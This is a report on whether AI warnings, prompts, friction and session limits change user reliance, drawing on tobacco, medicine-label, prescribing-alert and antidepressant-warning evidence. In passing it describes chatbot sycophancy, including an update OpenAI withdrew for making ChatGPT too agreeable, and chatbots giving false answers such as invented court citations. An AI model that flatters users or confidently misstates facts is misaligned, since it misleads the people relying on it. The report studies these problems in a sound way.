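# Which warnings, prompts, frictions and limits change how people use AI systems

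## What relying too much on AI means, and the ways of warning people about it

Overreliance on AI means acting on an AI system's wrong answer when checking it, or using one's own judgement, would have led to a better result. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea through decades of research on automation, including a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley that distinguished "misuse" (relying on a machine too heavily) from "disuse" (ignoring one that works). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have widened the problem because they answer questions on almost any subject and present invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones.

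Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behaviour, separate from how people feel about the system. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it has overrelied, even if he distrusts the tool. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but so do deadlines and heavy workloads. Someone with a low opinion of chatbots may still paste an answer into an email when short of time. A survey showing that a warning lowered people's trust therefore doesn't show whether they acted differently.

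Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or ignore a correct AI answer. People who have seen a machine make a mistake sometimes stop using it altogether, even where it would have helped them. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: a chatbot points out that two cold remedies contain the same painkiller, and the user takes only one. | Underreliance: the user waves the same advice away and takes both. |
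| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance: an AI summary gives a "normal range" for a liver test that ignores age and sex, and a patient with a worrying result cancels a check-up. | Appropriate reliance: a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a museum, and the user looks at the museum's website and goes earlier. |

The liver-test cell draws on a real case. Storyboard18 reported that Google removed AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for some medical queries after the Guardian found that they gave liver-test ranges without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity.

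A message that only makes people warier leads them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, which moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 answers in 100 right and the user accepts them all. A warning then makes the user reject one answer in ten, regardless of quality. On average, the user avoids one wrong answer and loses nine right ones. That can still be worthwhile if the wrong answer was a dangerous dose and the right ones were restaurant tips. Verification means checking an AI answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. It takes some time, but it can help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

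Some uses don't fit the table well. Nobody can mark an answer to "should I leave my husband?" right or wrong, and the worry there is often sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and validate users even when they are wrong. Someone could also spend long evenings with a chatbot for a month without it making a single false statement. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for the habit of substituting a machine for one's own thinking, and distinguish it from misplaced reliance on a particular answer.

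People who know that AI systems make mistakes can still rely on them too much. NEJM Clinician summarised a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions did not. Because the errors were planted and the cases fictitious, the trial does not show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

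### Four formats

A warning label shows every user the same message about a risk, whatever the answer or situation. Whether someone asks for a pancake recipe or a drug dose, ChatGPT displays the same label: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

An in-context prompt is a message or cue that appears at the moment of decision and concerns the content or action at hand. Gemini's "double-check" button, which Google described in its 2024 help text, produced such prompts. It ran a web search on the statements in an answer, then coloured a statement green if it found similar content and orange if it found content that seemed to differ. Microsoft's *Google Gemini* presents the feature as an example of making clear how well a system can do its job. By October 2026 the same help article, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described only a Sources button. A panel of source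 links is a weaker prompt, because the user still has to work out which statements are doubtful.

Friction is an added step, delay or effort that slows an action without forbidding it. A chatbot might hold back its "copy" button for a few seconds, or ask whether the user has opened any of the sources. One variant, cognitive forcing, makes people think first by asking for their own answer before showing the chatbot's.

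A session limit is a reminder, pause or cut-off that depends on time or amount of use. OpenAI introduced a mild one on 4 August 2025 and announced it in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). During a long session, a box appears with the words "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The trigger is the length of the session, regardless of how good the answers were.

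### From notice to action

For any of these messages to save someone from a wrong answer, the user must notice the message, understand it, believe that it applies to the answer on the screen and check that answer. The check must then find the error, and the user must change their decision. Even if 80% of users got through each of these six steps (an invented figure), only about 26% of those shown the message would end up deciding differently (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

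*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output, with a focus on chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer in their own name. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (whether the response affects the decision). It also separates attempted from successful verification, because many people try to check a response and find nothing.

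None of these guarantees the next. A user may doubt an answer and act on it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study that logged 77 people using a chatbot into which the researchers had inserted plausible misinformation. Accepting false statements despite hesitating over them was one mark of the heavy overreliers. A user may also reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it, which looks like success if the answer was false but is underreliance if it was true.

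Users can doubt an answer because it looks odd or contradicts something they know, or because they know that AI often gets that type of content wrong, as it does with citations, figures and policy terms. Fluent falsehoods show few signs of error, so knowing which types of content are error-prone should matter a lot, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people scrutinise some types harder. They also point out that an organisation that posts a disclaimer usually markets the same system as reliable, which may undermine the warning.

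Some lawyers have relied too much on AI by failing to check its output. In one well-known American case, lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that a language model had made up. Lawyers know how to look up a case, and courts have treated such filings as professional failures to verify. A public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by May 2026.

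Research has focused on reliance more than on the steps that lead to it. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. When a warning in one of these studies has no effect, readers usually cannot tell whether people overlooked it, dismissed it, or checked and missed the error. These failures call for different remedies. For example, a larger typeface does not help someone who read the warning but had no practical way to check.

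### Reading the evidence

Most of the stronger evidence on warnings comes from randomised trials, which decide by chance who sees a warning, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the one they had not chosen. One group saw ChatGPT's standard one-line warning displayed prominently, and the other did not. Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

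Those two figures are nearly identical, but a trial of this size could have missed a real effect. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. In this trial the odds ratio for switching was 1.09, where 1 would mean that the warning made no difference, and the interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59. The warning could therefore have halved the odds of switching or doubled them, and either would fit the data. "No effect found" is a fair description, but "fail", the word in the title, is too strong for these data. The cases were ambiguous by design, with signs of both diagnoses, so the trial could measure whether students took advice, but not whether they took bad advice.

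When the outcome is a score, researchers often report a standardised effect, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points and a prompt raises the average by 2, *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a random person from the prompted group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the prompt did nothing.

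### What products show today

The companies' help pages are franker than the single line on the screen. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that ChatGPT may express high confidence in an incorrect answer, and advises people to use it for a first draft and not as a final source. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* asks users to scrutinise any high-stakes advice and to open the sources that Claude cites. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* goes furthest, telling people not to rely on Gemini's responses as medical, legal or financial advice. But users have to go looking for these pages.

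A warning can be poorly placed even when it is next to the answer. A February 2026 Guardian report, which ran in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that the health summaries searchers first saw had no disclaimer. Searchers had to click "Show more" to get one, and it was below all the additional text, in smaller and lighter type. Google replied that the summaries themselves often recommend seeking medical attention.

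Press reports have claimed that chatbots have almost stopped including disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. The claim comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), which used 500 health questions of the kind people type into search engines, covering symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, the researchers put each question three times to models released from 2022 onwards. They counted the answers that included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers at all.

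The later figures in that series are more reliable than the earliest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety. Most of the 2024 average also comes from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%. The study's parallel figure for medical images, a drop from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models of 2025, still put disclaimers on 68.8% of chest X-rays, and a simple average over the four models is closer to 10%.

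The results depend even more on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and they found the opposite. They gave four models 227 real messages from patients to online doctors, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended consulting a professional, more urgently when the symptoms were more serious. They graded each answer only by its strongest element, on a scale from no disclaimer to "seek medical attention immediately", so their result does not show how many answers also included a statement like "I am not a doctor".

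Other counts from 2026 vary widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of chatbots on low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reported explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found almost none on chest X-rays from late versions of the same model. Differences in the questions probably explain part of this variation. Sharma and colleagues also used programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. The safest reading is that by early 2025, statements that the model lacks medical competence had become rare in answers to short health questions, but advice to see a doctor had not.

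### The positions in the dispute

Whether the loss of that sentence matters depends on what one thinks warnings do. One approach is to make them prominent. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT told the Guardian that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust, and Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted Google's disclaimer at the very top, in type as large as the rest. A second approach is to warn people at the moment of decision, about the particular claim or action. A third is to slow people down or limit their use. A fourth is to change the system so that there is less to warn about. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. Sceptics of routine warnings disagree with the first approach. They expect habituation, in which people respond less to a message as it is repeated, and they suspect that a standing disclaimer helps the company more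 than the user. Blanchard and colleagues, who found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings, doubt that it helps even the company much. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

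## The case for prominent warnings: what cigarette packs show

Officials who want large warnings on digital products often cite the cigarette pack. In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, called on Congress to require a warning label on social media platforms. Fortune (2024) reported that he cited tobacco studies as evidence that labels can raise awareness and change behaviour. New York adopted such a law in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul compared its labels to those on tobacco and alcohol. JURIST's *New York governor signs bill requiring warning labels on addictive social media* reports that platforms may not hide the labels in their terms of service.

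The precedent also gives supporters of AI warnings a decent reply to trials in which a disclaimer changes nothing. ChatGPT's one-line warning resembles the sentences that American law has required on the side of cigarette packs since 1985. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) call these warnings stale and ineffective, and they want larger, graphic ones in their place. The medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial saw ChatGPT's warning displayed prominently, but the wording was still vague. On this view, a failed disclaimer shows only that a vague sentence does little, and a proper warning would name a specific harm, take up a good part of the screen and appear every time.

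A pack-a-day smoker sees a cigarette pack about 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*. Advertising can't match that exposure, and it costs far more. Brewer and colleagues put the price of one national anti-smoking campaign at $54 million for three months. Because labels reach nearly every smoker, even a small effect on each could lead many people to quit. A World Health Organization treaty calls for large warnings, and by 2021 more than 120 countries required pictures. In the United States, tobacco companies' lawsuits stalled picture warnings. Writing for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Myers (2016) pressed the FDA to put them on the top half of every pack, front and back, in *New Study on Effectiveness of Graphic Cigarette Warnings Should Prompt FDA*.

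### How a picture might lead someone to quit

Noar and colleagues describe the process as a chain. The smoker notices the warning and reacts with fear or disgust and by thinking about the harm. Those reactions change attitudes and beliefs, then intentions, and finally behaviour. Other people also see packs left on tables, so a warning can start conversations that reinforce these effects.

Much of this resembles how an AI warning has to work, since people must notice it and then act on it. But a smoker never has to work out whether a particular cigarette is harmful, and one who is frightened enough knows what to do.

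### Attitudes, attempts and quitting

The evidence is most plentiful for the early links. Noar and colleagues pooled 37 experiments, with a total of 33,613 participants, that compared picture warnings with text-only ones. Pictures did better on 20 of 25 outcomes, including holding attention longer, provoking stronger feelings and raising intentions to quit. But eight of those 20 are ratings of how effective people thought the warnings were, and Noar and colleagues know of no evidence that such ratings contribute directly to a warning's effect. Without them, pictures did better on 12 of 17 outcomes. The experiments typically showed the warnings on a computer screen. According to Brewer and colleagues, only one of them measured smoking itself, and it found no change among its 56 smokers.

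Brewer and colleagues tested warnings on real packs. For four weeks, 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina took their cigarettes to weekly appointments, where staff stuck labels on the packs. Half the smokers, chosen at random, got a picture with text covering the top half of the front and back. The rest got one of the existing text warnings on the side. During the trial, 40% of the picture group stopped smoking for at least a day in an attempt to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least seven days without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

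Out of every 100 smokers, about six more tried to quit and two more went a week without smoking. The second figure is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Both figures rely on smokers' own reports, which no chemical test checked, and some smokers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The trial also changed the warning's picture, size and position together, so it can't separate their effects. That hardly matters to a regulator deciding whether to adopt all three changes, but it matters a good deal to a chatbot designer, who can easily enlarge a sentence but has no obvious photograph to put beside it.

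Smokers with the pictures also reported more fear, thought more about the warning and talked about it more often (1.8 conversations in the past week against 1.2). *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2015) likewise found both emotional and thoughtful responses in a four-week trial. But Brewer and colleagues' two groups gave the same average rating, 3.4 out of 5, for how likely smoking was to harm them. The pictures seem to have worked without persuading smokers that smoking was more dangerous than they had thought. This weakens one objection to prominent AI warnings, that everybody already knows chatbots make mistakes, because a reminder can change what people do without telling them anything new.

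Both trials compared two kinds of warning, so neither showed how a warning would compare with none. Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, added a group that saw no warning and randomised 1,029 American adults who smoked these small cigars. For three weeks, two groups looked at mock packs online, one with graphic warnings and the other with the existing text warnings, while the third only answered surveys. At the end, intentions to quit were 2.9 on a four-point scale in the graphic group, 2.5 in the text group and 2.6 in the group without warnings.

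The results for quit attempts are harder to interpret. About 40% of the graphic group reported one at the end, against roughly 30% of each of the other groups, but the graphic group had also started higher (24% against 19% and 16%). Its increase was significantly larger than the text group's, but not significantly larger than that of people who saw no warning. The text warning did not clearly beat no warning on any of the reported measures. Advocates of prominent warnings would expect that, though "no warning" here means no extra warning, since these smokers said they saw one on their own cigar packs most of the time.

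Surveys can follow the chain further, but they give weaker evidence about cause. In 2016 an EU directive put pictures on 65% of the front and back of Dutch packs. *How the New European Union’s (Pictorial) Tobacco Health Warnings Influence Quit Attempts* (van Mourik, Candel and colleagues, 2019) then followed 1,017 smokers for a year. Smokers who noticed the warnings more were more worried about their health. Worried smokers had stronger intentions to quit, people with stronger intentions were more likely to try, and people who tried were more likely to succeed. The standardised coefficients for these four links, where 0 means no relationship, were 0.30, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.45. Their product is about 0.014. Two other routes, through attitudes to quitting and through the perceived views of other people, add roughly 0.02 between them. Noticing a warning therefore predicts quitting only weakly,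 even though each link is statistically significant.

The warnings may not have caused even that faint relationship. The survey had no comparison group, and it measured noticing and worrying at the same time, so worried smokers may have paid more attention to the packs. Smokers who noticed the warnings knew more about the risks of smoking, but that knowledge did not predict quitting, a negative result that fits the Brewer trial.

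Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, measured smoke exposure directly. They had 100 regular waterpipe (hookah) smokers in Florida smoke for up to 45 minutes on two occasions, first with a bare device and then with a pictorial warning on it at eye level. Carbon monoxide in the breath rose by 26.6 parts per million with the warning and 34.2 without it, and the median number of puffs was 84 with the warning and 95 without it. The researchers did not randomize the order because they wanted to keep the warning from influencing the session without it. People may smoke less on a second visit to a laboratory anyway, and this design cannot separate that from the effect of the picture.

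### Smokers who were not ready to quit

Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, ran a longer trial and backed up smokers' reports with saliva tests. They recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who had no plans to quit, and for three months sold them cigarettes in one of three packs: the usual branded pack, a pack with Australian warning images of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby or throat cancer, or a plain olive pack with no branding and only the standard American text.

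Smokers with the graphic packs thought about quitting more often than those with branded packs, and came to rate their cigarettes as less satisfying. The plain packs had no such effect on satisfaction, so removing the branding was apparently not enough. But the images did not change how much people smoked. After three months, 5.5% of the graphic group and 4.7% of the branded group had gone 30 days without a cigarette. All three groups had cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and the images also made no difference to levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

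The San Diego trial contradicts the Brewer trial less than it first appears to. Only 16 people in the San Diego trial quit for 30 days, and the odds ratio for quitting, 1.1, has a confidence interval from 0.32 to 3.79. The Brewer trial's ratio for seven-day quitting, 1.53, lies well inside that interval. The San Diego results on consumption are more informative, because they rule out a reduction more than about two cigarettes a day larger than the branded group's.

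The participants also differed. Brewer and colleagues accepted smokers whether or not they planned to quit, and about a quarter had tried to quit in the previous month. Perhaps graphic warnings lead people to quit if they are already inclined to, and only trouble the rest. Neither trial tested this directly, but it would explain why their results differed.

The San Diego smokers who received graphic packs did hide them more often. Pierce, Kealey and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*, asked participants by text message whether they had kept their packs out of sight. In the graphic group, the share who did so at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57% within four weeks and stayed near that level until the packs ran out. A month later, it had returned to its starting level. Hiding packs might benefit teenagers by making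 smoking less visible to them, but the warning did not change how many cigarettes the smokers themselves smoked. A researcher who counted any visible reaction as success would still have judged the warning effective.

### Warnings over the years

Warning labels stay in use for much longer than four weeks or three months. Pang, Saleme and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, reviewed 35 studies that followed people over time and found that warnings in every format lost effectiveness through habituation, which prominence doesn't prevent. In one comparison they include, by Hitchman and colleagues, Canada's picture warnings lost more of their effect than the text warnings in the United States, but they had started from a higher level and remained more effective throughout. More encouragingly, smokers' reactions to Thailand's picture warnings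 showed no decline for several years.

Rotating warnings is the usual remedy for wear-out, but the evidence for it is mixed. A study of Australia, Canada and the UK found that alternating two sets of warnings did not appear to slow wear-out compared with keeping a single set, and suggested that size might matter more. Replacing old warnings with new ones looks more promising. When Australia and Canada introduced larger warnings about diseases that earlier packs had not mentioned, smokers' sense of risk rose. It also rose in Mexico, where new pictures covered the same diseases as before. In Canada, awareness of particular harms rose when the government added warnings about them and fell when it removed those warnings. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what smokers noticed, knew or felt, and it is much less clear whether new labels also renew the effect on quitting.

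Swapping one chatbot warning sentence for another on a schedule would probably do little, but writing new warnings about newly discovered types of error might do more. This extrapolates from pictures on cigarette packs to text on screens, so it needs to be tested on chatbots.

It is hard to tell from national statistics whether labels reduce smoking over the long run, because governments rarely introduce labels alone. Taxes, advertising restrictions, indoor smoking bans and media campaigns tend to arrive in the same years, and smoking may have been falling already. Pang and colleagues rated all 26 non-randomised studies in their review as having at least a moderate risk of bias, mostly for reasons like these. Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis that linked graphic labels to less smoking and a 60-country analysis that found no link. They suggest that labels may work best by strengthening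 other measures. Chatbot disclaimers usually come without such measures.

### What carries over to AI

Lee (2024), in *Social Media Isn’t Like Smoking. Warnings Won’t Work*, rejected the comparison even for social media, arguing that Murthy's labels would do little to change harmful habits and that stronger action was necessary. But a study reported by Broderick (2026), in *Could social media warning labels change young people's habits?*, found that labels about health harms may discourage teenagers and young adults from using the platforms. Both sides agree that success would mean less use, or less of the harmful kind. Smoking warnings have an even simpler aim, because smoking any fewer cigarettes is better for health.

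An AI warning has to separate good answers from bad ones. In the earlier example, a user who rejected one answer in ten, right or wrong, lost nine right answers for every wrong one avoided. A little algebra shows when such a trade is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *B* the benefit of using a right answer and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. Suppose a warning makes the user reject a fraction *r* of all answers, regardless of quality. For each answer the user receives, the warning saves *r*(1 − *p*)*L* on average and costs *rpB*. It does more good than harm only if

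*L*/*B* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

When 90% of answers are right, as in that example, a blunt warning is justified only if a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as a right one does good. At 98%, a wrong answer must do at least 49 times as much, so a blunt warning becomes harder to justify as the system improves.

The condition no longer contains the fraction *r*. Making the warning larger or more frightening raises *r*, which multiplies any gain or damage but can't turn one into the other. With cigarettes, *p* is effectively zero, so the condition always holds and a stronger warning is always better. Tobacco researchers can therefore reasonably treat prominence as a virtue in itself.

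The calculation changes if the warning helps people tell wrong answers from right ones. Suppose it leads them to reject 30% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, 90 of them right, they would avoid three wrong answers and lose 4.5 right ones on average. The warning would then do more good than harm if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The tobacco trials provide no evidence on whether a prominent AI warning would have this effect, because they had no good cigarettes for smokers to reject by mistake.

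A defender of prominent warnings can fairly reply that they are meant to make people check answers, and that checking a right answer takes only a minute or two. Then *B* in the condition shrinks to the loss of that time, and even a blunt warning may be worth having. This argument works if the user has some way to check and the check usually finds the error. Brewer and colleagues had removed a quitting helpline's telephone number from their labels, and they suspect that including it would have strengthened the effect, because fear fades quickly unless people can act on it at once. A chatbot could similarly link to the official dosage leaflet beside an answer about a medicine. The Dutch survey gives some reason for caution, since the packs there did carry a helpline number and smokers who noticed the warnings more were no more confident that they could quit.

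Prominent warnings like those on cigarette packs fit best where a wrong answer could do great harm and the user can easily get a right one elsewhere. A parent who sees a warning when asking a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a baby can ring a pharmacist, and loses only a few minutes if the chatbot had the dose right. The same warning on a pancake recipe would protect nobody, and the extra repetition would lead people to pay less attention to it.

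## The case against routine warnings: medicine labels and prescribing alerts

Medicines are a closer comparison for AI than cigarettes are. Most people who take a prescribed drug benefit from it, so a warning should change how they use it without scaring them off. Pharmacists, hospitals and regulators have issued such warnings for decades, and sceptics of routine warnings draw some of their best evidence from that experience.

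Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, make the broadest version of the sceptics' argument. They oppose mandated disclosure, in which the law makes a business or professional give people information, such as loan terms or privacy notices, and then leaves the decision to them. Ben-Shahar wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) trace the failure to incentives. Legislators who mandate a notice appear to have dealt with a problem at almost no public expense. The company must issue the notice but has no reason to make it persuasive. People receive so many notices that reading them all would not be worth the time.

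This reasoning leads some people to suspect that a chatbot's standing disclaimer helps the company more than the user. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) urges policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help. For painkiller overdoses, that might mean requiring smaller packs instead of a longer leaflet.

Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) argue in *Disclosure* that people have limited attention, so every notice competes with all the others. People also prefer to avoid unwelcome information, and they judge probabilities badly. Loewenstein and colleagues find that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but changes the behaviour of the organisation that discloses, for better or worse. A restaurant that has to post its hygiene grade may clean its kitchen. An adviser who has admitted a conflict of interest may feel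 freer to give biased advice (moral licensing). An AI company that has posted a disclaimer could feel less pressure to fix its system's errors.

### Reading a medicine bottle

Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues showed American patients ordinary pharmacy labels and asked them how they would take the medicine. *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* reports that 46% of adults at community health centres misunderstood at least one label, and that 53% of patients in other research struggled with the stickers that carry extra warnings. Some patients could repeat "take two tablets by mouth twice daily" word for word but still got the day's total wrong, which they had to work out by multiplying the two numbers.

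The exact share is uncertain, since *Comprehensibility of a personalized medication overview compared to usual-care prescription drug labels* reports Davis's 2006 figure as 37%. In a Korean survey of 375 adults, *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2022) found that participants misunderstood only 9% of prescription instructions and 20% of the words on over-the-counter labels. The 9% is a rate per instruction, so a large share of patients can still misread at least one. Someone with a 9% chance of misreading each of five labels has about a 38% chance of misreading at least one (1 − 0.91⁵), if the errors are independent.

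Much of the trouble with these warnings is their wording. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, describes a study in which Webb and colleagues interviewed 85 adults, showed them common warning stickers, and found that most of the messages confused them. The study recommended replacing "external" with "on your skin", and "prolonged or excessive exposure" with "limit your time in the sun", both of which tell people something they can do.

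These studies used interviews and surveys, so they measure comprehension rather than behavior. A patient who misreads the bottle may take the right dose anyway because a pharmacist explained it. Still, "Check important info" has the same weakness as the old stickers, because it leaves the user to decide which information is important and what counts as checking it.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

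Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's allergies and other drugs. If it finds a conflict, it interrupts the doctor with an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. These alerts are the closest parallel to a message on every AI answer, because the same person sees them many times a day in the middle of other work.

Doctors override most prescribing alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, calls rates above 90% a robust finding and attributes the problem more to the volume and poor targeting of alerts than to careless clinicians. Doctors who receive more alerts per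 patient pay less attention to each one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become automatic after enough false alarms, so that doctors also miss the alerts that matter.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring good advice, though. One academic medical centre in the December 2025 review generated 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. The review gives no override rate for this hospital, but suppose it was 90%, or 43 of the 48 alerts. Doctors could have reached that rate by dismissing only insignificant alerts, which would show very good judgement, or by dismissing alerts at random, which would mean missing three or four of the four that mattered.

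Some reviews also credit prescribing software with large safety gains, including reductions in hospital medication errors of as much as 81%. Not all of that reduction can be attributed to alerts, because ordering by computer also removes illegible handwriting and helps with dose calculations. The July 2026 review estimates that errors of those types fall by about half. This gain comes from changing the system and doesn't depend on anyone heeding a warning.

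Hospitals can't just delete the useless alerts, because doctors disagree about which ones are useless. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning system that predicted with 91% to 96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override. But a filter trained on overrides could also hide alerts that doctors override by mistake.

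A disclaimer shown on every chatbot answer is less informative than a drug alert. The alert appears because the software found something in the patient's record, so even a poor one carries a little information. The disclaimer appears whether or not the answer is wrong, so if the chatbot is right 98% of the time, 98% of the disclaimers are false alarms.

### The boxed warning on antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reserves its most prominent warning, a black-bordered box in a drug's official labelling, for serious risks. In October 2004, after a year of public advisories, it ordered one for all antidepressants. The warning initially covered children and adolescents, and the FDA extended it to include young adults in 2007.

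The evidence came from 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients, in which 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo (Dawson and Pies, 2026, *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*). None of the participants died by suicide, but most trials had excluded people who were actively suicidal. Similarly, in a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents, 9.2% of those taking fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 2.7% of those on placebo (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*).

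The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients closely for suicidal thoughts, especially at the start of treatment, but they apparently didn't. The systematic review *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) found only one study that had measured such monitoring, and that study detected no increase. Fewer than 5% of young patients received the recommended monitoring either before or after the warning, according to *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?*.

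But prescribing fell sharply. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) analysed records from 11 American health plans covering about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. It used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from the years before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the expected level among adolescents, 24% below among young adults and 14.5% below among adults aged 30 to 64.

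About 2.3% of adolescents would otherwise have received an antidepressant in a given quarter, and about 1.6% did. Critics object that this drop is only 0.70 percentage points, but it is also a 31% fall, which is the more useful number for judging whether the warning deterred people from treatment.

The box itself may not have caused all of the drop, because newspapers ran alarming headlines at the same time and drug companies may have cut their advertising. The effect may also have been temporary. *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides* (2021), a letter by Spielmans and Parry, cites survey research in which youth prescribing had returned to its earlier level by 2009, although use in Lu's 11 health plans had not. In the Netherlands and the UK, use of the main class of antidepressants dipped after similar warnings but doubled overall between 2000 and 2010, according to *A 10-Year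 Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*.

### Did the warning cause harm?

Lu and colleagues also counted poisonings with psychotropic (mind-altering) drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts. These rose by 21.7% among adolescents (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 38.5%) and by 33.7% among young adults. That was two more poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and four more per 100,000 young adults, or about 77 extra poisonings in all. Suicides did not change in any age group.

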